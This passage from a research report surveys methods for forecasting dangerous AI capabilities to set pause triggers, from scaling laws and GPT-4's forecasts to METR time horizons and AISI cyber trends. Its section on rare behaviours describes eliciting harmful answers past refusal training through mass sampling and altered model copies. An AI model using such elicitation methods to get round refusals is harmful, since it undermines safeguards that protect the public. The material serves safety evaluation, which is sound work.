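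DeepMind then tested the forecast. Gopher's training had used 5.8 × 10²³ operations, about 190 times the largest budget in one of the team's main sets of experiments. The fits predicted that the best model for that budget would be a quarter of Gopher's size and trained on four times the data. The team trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, scoring 67.5 percent on the MMLU exam questions against Gopher's 60. The forecast was right that a smaller model trained on more data would do better, but it was less precise about the best size. One of the three fitting methods put the best model at 40 billion parameters, and Chinchilla had 70 billion.

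A developer who had relied on the 2020 law for a pause trigger would have forecast Gopher's scores reasonably well but underestimated Chinchilla's, although the two models used the same compute. Effective compute is meant to count gains like this one, but a developer can include such a gain in its forecast only after someone has discovered the better training recipe.

### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known forecast of a frontier model from small runs is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI wanted the forecast because it could not tune a run of that size by trial and error. Shortly after training began, without looking at partial results, its engineers predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code kept out of the training data. They fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The final loss was very close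 to the prediction, though OpenAI published a chart without stating the error.

OpenAI's forecast over a factor of 10,000 in compute seems to conflict with the small-scale experiments, where predictions became unreliable much sooner. The range of compute in the data may explain the difference. OpenAI's chart covers about ten orders of magnitude, so the small runs behind the forecast spanned roughly six, while the runs that Lourie and colleagues fitted spanned less than two. A wider range makes it easier to estimate where the curve is bending.

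OpenAI also forecast a skill. HumanEval is a test in which a model writes short Python functions and a program checks whether they work. OpenAI tried each problem many times on each small model and recorded the share of attempts that passed. It then fitted the average logarithm of the pass rate to another power law:

−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

An invented example for a single problem shows how this works. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the left-hand side by 0.7, and that the forecaster can measure only the first three models:

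| Compute, relative to the large model | −ln(pass rate) | Pass rate | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 3.29 | 4% | measured |
| 1/10,000 | 2.30 | 10% | measured |
| 1/1,000 | 1.61 | 20% | measured |
| 1/100 | 1.13 | 32% | forecast |
| 1/10 | 0.79 | 45% | forecast |
| 1 | 0.55 | 58% | forecast |

The engineers registered their predictions before GPT-4 had finished training, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI published a chart for, and almost as accurate for four others. GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems, which for a pause trigger would be an error on the side of caution.

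The 15 problems that OpenAI left out matter more to a pause trigger than the ones it kept. The method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so every small model must solve every problem at least once in a large number of attempts. The omitted problems were the hardest and did not meet that condition. A dangerous ability that warrants a capability threshold is likely to fail it too, since the small models cannot do it at all.

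OpenAI also reported a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which the trend in smaller models failed to predict GPT-4's performance. The task is to judge whether a bet was sensible when it was made, whatever the outcome. Among OpenAI's earlier models, the larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a poor score, and if the task had measured a dangerous capability, the forecast would have given no warning.

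The evidence from GPT-4 is good but narrow. It covers one training run, one measure of loss and one coding test, and OpenAI chose which forecasts to publish.

### From loss to the score on one test

Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss get the same scores, which suggests a simple method of forecasting a larger model's loss and converting it to a score. In the best cases, plotting the score against a transformed loss, such as e raised to the power of the loss, gives nearly a straight line.

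In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests that Gadre and colleagues had used to argue that scores scale reliably. Scores improved smoothly enough to forecast on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the rest, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a trend.

Small changes in method could also alter the results. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores rose and fell in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean line in another group's, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. In another comparison, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on a second when the team measured loss on web text, but worse when it measured loss on programming code. The models in both projects were small by current standards,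 and the researchers allow that better techniques may solve some of these problems. But a developer changes its training data from one generation to the next, and the link between loss and score is only dependable while the data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues describe the same limit in their 2026 paper, where they say their method can help compare model designs but has little power to predict large-scale results when the data change.

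Schaeffer, who led the "mirage" paper, found a reason why multiple-choice tests are especially hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, took five families of open models and twelve standard tests, and followed each question through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a mark:

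1. The model gives a probability to the right answer, out of everything it could have written.
2. The tester discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one.
3. The model gets a mark if the right answer has the highest probability of the options.

At each step, the team measured how strongly the result for each question correlated with training compute. On one set of school science questions, about 90 percent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step, but only 40 percent did at the second, and the correlations weakened further at the third. The pattern was the same on the other tests. Using the Brier score instead of the mark did not restore the correlations.

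A model gets a multiple-choice question right only if it gives the right option more probability than any wrong one, so predicting the right option's probability isn't enough to forecast the score. As models grow, they tend to put more probability on both the right option and plausible wrong ones, because they are learning what an answer to the question would look like. A model can go from 0.30 on the right option and 0.25 on the best wrong one to 0.40 and 0.45, and lose the mark even though the right option's probability rose. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such shifts don't cancel out over many questions. A forecaster would therefore also have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question, and nobody has shown that this works.

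These are correlations within families of models with at most 13 billion parameters, so they do not measure how many points a forecast would miss by. But they give a developer a reason to extrapolate the probability of the right answer rather than the exam score.

Flat scores can also mislead forecasters. In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) tested Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on 250 of the mathematics questions in MMLU. Accuracy stayed between 19 and 20 percent across this 240-fold range of size, while the loss on the answers fell by 31 percent, from 3.1 to 2.1. But on arithmetic, the same models improved from 2 percent to 31 percent. Marín concluded that models of this type hit a ceiling on knowledge tasks and gain little from growing beyond one or two billion parameters.

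The data support a weaker claim. If Marín measured the loss on the option's letter, even the largest model did worse than guessing evenly among the four options, which gives a loss of 1.39. Its falling loss may show only that it was learning the test's format. The models were also old when Marín tested them in January 2024, as the paper notes, and GPT-4 had by then scored 86 percent on MMLU as a whole. The models were probably too small, as with GPT-3's chance-level score on word meanings. Du and colleagues saw a similar flat stretch on MMLU before scores began to climb.

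### Fitting many public models at once

A developer's own small training runs are few and expensive, but thousands of publicly released models are available to compare. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about 100 of them without training any new ones. A model from one company may perform much better than another company's model trained with the same compute. To account for this, the paper assumes that all models improve along the same small set of underlying abilities, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities.

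Suppose model family A reaches a given set of scores with a quarter of the compute that family B needs. A forecaster can then count each unit of A's compute as four of B's and use the scores of B's larger models to predict those of A's next model. The same adjustment converts training compute into effective compute.

Ruan and colleagues report that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve under this method and were predictable from small models. They also report predicting how well GPT-4 and similar models carried out multi-step tasks as agents from their scores on simpler tests. That would be useful for a pause trigger, since agent tests are slow and sometimes hazardous. However, the models were already public, so the team was reconstructing existing results, which is easier than predicting the scores of a model that nobody has trained. The method also can't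 forecast an ability that improves separately from the ones in the fit.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how high a good model can score at a given level of compute after fine-tuning and other finishing work. This is closer to what a safety policy needs than the average model's score. They collected about 5,000 existing models and evaluated some 2,000 more. For each of six tests, they plotted the scores against the compute used to train the underlying model and drew an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98 percent of the models at each level of compute.

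The curve tracks the 98th percentile rather than the single best score. The best score tends to rise simply because more people try, and because some models cheat or get lucky. For instance, one fine-tuned version of a one-billion-parameter model scored 48 percent on hard mathematics problems, while the next-best version scored 8 percent. Using the 98th percentile is a drawback for a pause trigger, because a leading developer's newest model is likely to be in the top 2 percent that the curve leaves out.

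To see whether the curves hold over time, the team sorted the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curves to the models from one period and checked them against the models from the next.

| Test | What it covers | Attainable score at 10²⁴ operations | Did the curve hold for the next period's models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 82.8% | partly |
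| BBH | a mix of hard reasoning tasks | 70.0% | yes |
| MMLU-Pro | harder exam questions | 56.3% | yes |
| MATH level 5 | the hardest competition mathematics | 53.9% | no |
| MuSR | reasoning in several steps about a story | 53.5% | yes |
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | 42.4% | yes |

The headline figure is a calibration error of 2.2 percent on later models. The curve should have 98 percent of models below it, and the actual share differed from that by 2.2 percentage points on average. This does not mean that the forecasts came within 2.2 points of the models' scores. If the whole error went in one direction, 4.2 percent of models would beat the curve, about twice the intended 2 percent. A flat line that ignored compute had an error of 3.6 percent, so knowing the compute helped, but not enormously.

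Zhang and colleagues also left out the hardest part of the problem, because they checked each curve only at levels of compute that the earlier models had already reached. They showed that on four tests, next quarter's models will mostly not beat the old ceiling at the same compute. A developer about to train a model with ten times the compute needs to know how high the curve goes beyond the data, and the 2.2 percent doesn't measure that.

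The team estimated that the attainable score on MATH level 5 for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 percent in 2022 to 94 percent in 2026. A forecaster in 2022 who knew the exact size of every future model would still have missed nearly all of this gain, much of which came from better work done after the main training run. On MMLU-Pro, the estimate rose from 15 percent to 52 percent over the same period. That is also a large rise for a test on which the curve "held", though it is partly because newer models of a given size often train on more data.

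Forecasters have to judge which of these tests a dangerous ability resembles. Advice on weapons draws heavily on knowledge, and the curves for knowledge tests were steadier. Cyberattacks and AI research probably resemble mathematics more, because they depend on long chains of reasoning whose results a program can check, and developers can train models heavily on tasks like that. If so, the forecasts are least reliable for the abilities now closest to their thresholds. Nobody has fitted curves like these to dangerous abilities, and few developers release comparable scores.

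### What a developer can forecast from small runs

The next model's loss is the safest thing to forecast, provided the recipe and data stay the same and the small runs cover a wide range of compute. Average scores on established tests are the next safest. Gadre's group found that scores on individual tests were hard to predict but the average over dozens of tests followed a clearer trend. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they broke their six sets of scores into underlying factors. Three factors accounted for about 95 percent of the variation, but only one rose clearly with compute.

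A capability threshold, though, is usually defined by a specific ability, and an accurate forecast of an average score can miss the one weak step that determines whether an attack succeeds.

Dates are even harder to forecast, because scaling laws predict loss from compute under a fixed training recipe and don't include time. To predict a date, a forecaster must also estimate when the compute will be available and how fast the recipe will improve. The rate of improvement can change without warning, as Chinchilla showed. A forecast trigger avoids part of this problem because it only has to cover the developer's own next run.

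Before that next run, a developer can build on what OpenAI did for HumanEval by writing down the scores it expects on tests that smaller models partly pass, including easier versions of the dangerous task. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register such predictions for a range of abilities before each large run, and hoped other developers would do the same. With a public record of the misses, a developer could work out how much to add to its next forecast.

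A missed forecast is also useful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when new models repeatedly beat the old ceiling, the likely cause is a new recipe, and the forecaster should fit the curve again. For a pause trigger, the response should be stronger, because a model that beats its forecast on ordinary tests has probably beaten the forecast for the dangerous ability as well. The developer should test for that ability directly before continuing training.

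## Testing for an ability before ordinary tests show it

OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of its HumanEval forecast because its small models could not all solve them. If all of a developer's models score zero on a dangerous task, there is likewise no trend to extend. Researchers have tried to detect early signs of the ability in such models by sampling far more answers, training the models briefly on the task, and looking inside them for the parts that the ability will need. A finished model can also have an ability but show it so rarely that a test of a few thousand questions misses it.

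### Sampling until an answer passes

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) repeatedly asked a model the same question, checked each answer, and stopped after one or two correct answers or after 100,000 attempts. They estimated the success rate by dividing the number of correct answers by the number of attempts. If the second correct answer comes on attempt 8,000, the rate is 0.025 percent, which would appear as zero on an ordinary test.

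The team trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on program code and the other on code mixed with general text. For each question, they fitted the success rate to

success rate = e^(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters. This is the same kind of curve that OpenAI used, with model size in place of compute. They fitted it to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the scores of the largest. Where a question was too hard for the small models, they estimated the success rate from the loss on the correct answer.

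| Test | Training data | Forecast success rate | Actual success rate | Error, relative to actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | code | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval | code and text | 4.40% | 4.28% | 3% |
| Reasoning about dates | code and text | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% |
| Naming a film from emojis | code and text | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The team's headline figure, the 0.05 percent in the first row, is the best of the four. But even the film forecast is good for a success rate of about one in 400, on a task that other researchers had cited as an example of sudden emergence. The forecasts didn't extend far beyond the fitted models, though. The 2.4-billion-parameter model took about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, and the team tested nothing near 10 billion parameters.

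Hu and colleagues also tried eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. On three, the smallest models produced no correct answer in 100,000 attempts. On the other five, success rose faster with size than the curve allows, so a forecaster who extended the early trend would have underestimated the larger models. They call this accelerated emergence. They show mathematically that needing several steps can't explain it, because the hardest step eventually limits progress and growth slows. They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that the curve steepens when one that works badly in small models but improves quickly overtakes the rest. The evidence for this is thin, since they fitted the explanation to the curves afterwards, on 20 questions per task.

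For a cyberattack, a forecast could be wrong in either direction. A long chain of steps would make it too high, which is the safe direction, while several independent ways into a network could make it too low.

A developer could use this method now for short tasks that a program can check and that a model can't pass by guessing. For an hour-long task, 100,000 attempts would take about 11 years of running time, so testers would have to split the task into steps and sample each one separately. Before a developer could base a pause on the forecasts, someone would also have to show that the forecasts are accurate for much larger models, and over an increase in compute at least as large as the one between the developer's tests.

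### Fine-tuning as a preview

If heavy sampling still produces no correct answers, the developer can train the model on the task and see whether it learns. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this approach to forecast when abilities emerge in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Fine-tuning on examples of a task lets a weaker model do what otherwise only a stronger one could, and the more examples there are, the weaker the model can be. They measured how the point of emergence moves with the number of examples, then extended the trend down to the handful that fit in an ordinary prompt to estimate the point at which a model with no fine-tuning should start to beat chance.

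They assume that a score stays flat until the model's loss L falls to a critical value E, and then rises in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The critical value depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

The other letters are constants that the team fitted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ability appears at a loss of 2.30 when models are tuned on 4,000 examples, 2.15 with 1,000 and 2.00 with 250. Each fourfold cut in examples lowers the critical loss by 0.15. If that continues down to five examples, an untuned model should gain the ability at a loss of about 1.6.

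The team tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a set of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formula only to saved copies of the smallest model, which scored at or barely above chance on all four tests, and predicted when the larger models would improve. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true value. The team then discarded the later saved copies to see how early a forecast could succeed.

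| Test | What it covers | How far ahead the forecast worked, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | school mathematics word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

The method forecasts less than one model generation ahead. If each generation uses ten times the compute of the last, the method covers about 60 percent of the distance to the next one on MMLU (on a logarithmic scale) and under 30 percent on CommonsenseQA. A forecast reaching 4.3 times the compute would cover one of the fourfold intervals between tests in Anthropic's 2023 policy, leaving almost no time to respond. The other three forecasts would not cover a full interval.

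The team counted a forecast as successful if its error was within 0.1 nats, which is also a loose standard when measured in compute. Under Kaplan's power law, at a loss of about 1.8, an error of 0.1 nats is equivalent to a roughly threefold change in compute. Many of the forecasts came closer than that, but a forecast could count as a success and still be wrong by most of the increase in compute it was meant to cover.

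The method handled one change in training data. The second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different text from the first, did better than chance on MMLU earlier, and the forecasts ranked the two correctly. The team compared them by measuring both models' loss on the same outside text.

Snell and colleagues also applied their method to APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16 percent of them. The method predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). Nobody can check this prediction, because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

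For dangerous abilities, the fine-tuning results may be more useful than the forecast. If a model can do the task after a few hundred examples, anyone who steals its weights can probably get it to the same point. A developer could set the warning line at success after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, without forecasting anything. The developer would need a few hundred worked examples of the dangerous task or a harmless equivalent, and would have to guard the fine-tuned model as closely as the ability warrants. It would also need evidence that fine-tuning can preview the abilities of agents, models that act on their own over many steps. Snell and colleagues doubt that it works as well for agents, because an agent has to combine many skills and a small set of examples may not teach the combination.

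### Signs inside the model

A precursor is a measurable sign inside or around a model that appears before ordinary tests show the ability. The best-studied example is the previous-token head, a component that keeps track of which token came before each one. Induction heads, the copying mechanism mentioned earlier, rely on it. When a text repeats itself, an induction head finds the last place where the current token appeared and predicts the token that followed it there. The previous-token head forms first, so a developer who sees it can expect copying to follow.

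Gunner Howe turned this into a forecast in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint whose experiments ran on one consumer graphics card. Howe trained 30 two-layer models, identical except for the random seed, on an artificial language. Copying appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, depending on the seed. The previous-token head passed a set strength a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15 percent of the run, and the models reached that point in almost exactly the same order as they began copying (a rank correlation of 0.977). A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so it was detecting the change as it happened.

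*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives an earlier formula that uses the batch size and the length of text a model processes at once to predict when induction heads will emerge. The formula gives the same answer for every seed, so a developer can't use it to predict whether they will emerge early or late in a particular run.

Howe then wrote down a forecast rule and tested it on new settings without changing it. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs in a new language. But the lead of 975 steps depended on the training settings, and halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, the precursor appeared after a roughly constant proportion of the training steps needed to reach the ability, about 84 percent. A rule based on that proportion was right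 in 5 of 5 new runs.

To test for false alarms, Howe also trained 33 control runs in which copying could not form. Some models had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head, and others trained on text with no repetition. In the original language, the previous-token head never formed in these runs. Howe then built a language in which the head was useful for something else, and the simple alarm went off in all 10 runs where copying could not form. Also requiring a slight rise in copying behaviour at the same time removed every false alarm and gave more notice, a median of 1,900 steps. With no false alarms in 33 runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9 percent.

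Public models support the claim that the precursor appears before copying, but not the precise timing. In all five versions of Pythia that Howe examined, the precursor was visible at about 1 billion tokens of training, and copying appeared at about 2 billion. In the first OLMo model, from the research institute AI2, the precursor was strong at 8 billion tokens, and copying passed Howe's threshold by 12 billion. In OLMo-2, the precursor was present at 1 billion tokens, when the model could not copy at all, and copying had appeared by the next checkpoint, at 21 billion. Developers usually release one run for each setting, so these models can't be used to test whether the method predicts differences between seeds.

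Howe had set conditions in advance under which parts of the project would count as failures, and four of them were met:

- On one set of grokking runs, no alarm kept false alarms below 5 percent, because runs that never learned the rule showed more apparent progress than runs that were about to.
- Alarm thresholds tuned on one kind of task did not work on another.
- A probe that seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning failed on new runs. It had mostly been detecting the changes Howe made to the training, and not the coming ability.
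- No single training setting explained the length of the warning, which is why the rule now uses a proportion.

The third failure is a particular warning to developers, who change their training methods all the time.

Baherwani and colleagues found that abilities appear at random points in training. They also took the last saved copy of a model from before an ability appeared and replaced the attention patterns in 16 heads with those from the next copy, which recovered most of the ability. But the patterns had appeared between the same two saved copies as the ability, so a developer watching for the patterns would have had no warning. A useful precursor has to be a part of the mechanism that forms well before the mechanism is complete.

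Howe's result is compatible with theirs, because the precursor's timing also varies with the seed. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) presents its forecasts as a counterexample to the claim of randomness. Its formula, fitted to five Pythia models, used the timing of a precursor to predict when six other models would gain an ability, with a median error of 5 percent. However, this was an easy test, because five of the six were versions of Pythia trained on text with duplicates removed, and Howe found that the Pythia models all begin copying at about the same point. The lead time also depended heavily on the skill. The ability to learn from earlier text in ordinary documents appeared at the same time as the induction mechanism, while the ability to infer labels from a few examples took about five times as long to appear.

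If a large training run followed the same proportions as Howe's small ones and the precursor appeared on day 50, the ability would most likely arrive about nine days later, with a range of 5 to 18 days. METR's protocol takes a month, so a developer would have to pause when the precursor appeared or have its tests ready to run within days.

The larger obstacle is finding precursors at all, since nobody knows which internal parts of a model would form before skill at cyberattacks or weapons design. A frontier developer would also need its own training runs that block the ability, such as runs of smaller models without the relevant data, to learn how often the alarm goes off falsely. It would have to recalibrate the alarm whenever it changed its training recipe.

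### Abilities that a model has but rarely shows

A finished model may already have some dangerous abilities that only its refusal training hides. Asking each question once is a poor way to check whether the refusals hold against determined users.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them when it had one attempt at each, and at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when it had 10,000. The figure for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 1 percent to 27 percent. Another model graded the answers, and even a very accurate grader will make some mistakes over 10,000 attempts, so the true figures may be lower.

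A released model faces far more requests than any test contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use a small test to predict how bad the worst requests in a large deployment will be. They first measure the probability p that each test request produces the harmful output. They then convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and use only the ten highest scores.

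The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow a simple pattern. Here, if the pattern holds, the worst score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Equivalently, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln p by the same factor. In this invented example the factor is 0.75, and the developer has tested 1,000 requests:

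| Number of requests | −ln p for the worst request | Chance that the worst request produces the harmful output | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5% | forecast |

The team tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when the team forecast 90,000 requests from 900. They were too low 34 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten often missed by far more.

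Most of these forecasts predicted the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and they drew the test and deployment requests from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user requests marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast for the worst request was too low. A forecast can fail this way when the test contains none of a rare but dangerous kind of request, because a curve fitted to the ordinary requests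 can't reveal the rare ones. If one request in a hundred million breaks a model's refusals, a test of a million will probably include none, while a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by fine-tuning it until its worst failures fall on the line the forecast assumes. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 and 60. But they fine-tuned only models with at most 8 billion parameters, and they warn that training a model on a risk score can make the score a worse guide to the real risk.

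The number of samples needed is easier to reduce. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and reduce the weight of each answer by how much likelier the copy was than the original to write it. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely to write a particular answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. This works when the model has the knowledge but usually withholds it. It wouldn't find a skill the model lacks, because the altered copy would lack it too.

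These forecasts suit a trigger for restricting release better than one for halting training, because they apply only once the ability exists. Jones and colleagues suggest running them on live traffic. A developer could open a model to a small group, forecast how harmful the worst request would be at ten times the traffic, and widen access only if the forecast stayed well below a set limit. The developer would also have to keep adding new kinds of attack to the test, because people who want the harmful answer will change their requests when the old ones fail.

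## Forecasting from trends across released models and from expert judgment

Forecasts from small runs need access to a developer's own models, and scaling laws predict a score without a date. Trends across released models avoid both problems. Anyone can test each new model as it comes out, plot its score against its release date and extend the line. The line also includes gains from better training recipes, which a scaling law misses. But extending it assumes that progress will continue at the same pace, and a forecaster can't tell from the line when the pace will change.

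The best-known trend across released models is in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the results, describes the method, which METR introduced in March 2025. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them as fast as they can, averages the successful times, and uses expert estimates for the rest. It then gives each model six attempts at every task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

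P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a task takes a person, P is the model's chance of completing it, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to the forum thread tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8, which gives these success rates:

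| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

A 50 percent horizon summarizes performance across many tasks, and a model's chance of success on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer worried about a particular attack needs to know which of these groups it belongs to.

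To get a trend, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date for each model that set a new record, and fits a straight line:

log₂(h) = a + d/T

Here d is the release date in days, a is a constant, and T is the horizon's doubling time in days. METR also tried a straight line on the ordinary scale and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Both fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 less well. METR did not use a curve that levels off, because the data showed no slowing and tiny changes in them would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

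### How the choice of models changes the forecast

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons on a larger set of tasks and published three doubling times, which differ only in the start date of the fit. The table extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and which had a 50 percent horizon of 320 minutes. The dates are arithmetic extrapolations, not METR's forecasts.

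| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon reaches a work week (40 hours) | Horizon reaches a work month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196.5 days | June 2027 | July 2028 |
| since 2023 | 130.8 days | December 2026 | September 2027 |
| since 2024 | 88.6 days | August 2026 | February 2027 |

The three forecasts start from the same model on the same day, but the dates they give for a work-month time horizon differ by up to 17 months. Fitting the trend to a longer period includes more models, so one unusual result matters less, but it also includes years when developers trained models differently. METR's confidence interval for the middle estimate of the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, wide enough to move the work-month date by several months in either direction.

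METR has since updated the trend, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so the fit since 2024 predicted week-long tasks about a month too early, the fit since 2023 three months too late, and the fit to all the data nine months too late. This comparison is rough because the new tasks differ from the old ones. A forecaster in January 2026 also could not have known that the fit with the fewest models would do best.

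Part of the apparent speed-up came from a change in the tasks. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty.

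*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a further problem with measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. It refitted METR's results for 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily. Difficulty therefore increased much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

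GPT-4's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was an hour, so the leading models crossed the easy stretch of the scale between those two releases. Some of the rapid growth in those years may have come from the scale itself, in which case a forecaster who extended the trend would have expected too much growth afterwards. But the horizon has kept doubling quickly well beyond 30 minutes, so the easy stretch can't explain the whole speed-up.

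### The cyber trend that broke twice

The clearest test of trend forecasting for a dangerous ability is *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It applies the time-horizon method to tasks such as reverse engineering software and exploiting weaknesses in websites. AISI uses an 80 percent success rate and allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task. Human experts timed over a third of the tasks, and AISI relied on expert estimates for the others.

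In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both performed well above either trend.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, could do cyber tasks of about 16 minutes at 80 percent reliability. Getting from there to eight hours takes almost five doublings, which would have taken until about the end of 2028 on the November estimate and until about August 2027 on the February estimate. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This result doesn't establish an exact horizon, because there were only six tasks and AISI had little human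 timing data for them, but the forecasts were late by well over a year.

AISI had tested its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, which moved the doubling time only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks gave 4.2 months, which seemed to confirm the estimate. These checks showed that the trend described past models well, but they couldn't show that the next model would follow it. A developer that treated 4.1 to 5.0 months as the full range of possible future doubling times would have set its limit on growth far too low.

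AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, and two models released within weeks of each other are too little evidence to tell. If the break was isolated, the horizon would continue to double every 4.7 months from a higher starting point. If the trend is faster, forecasts made with the old rate would be further off each time. The distinction matters less for a pause trigger, because the fastest growth the developer plans for has to cover a jump of this size in either case.

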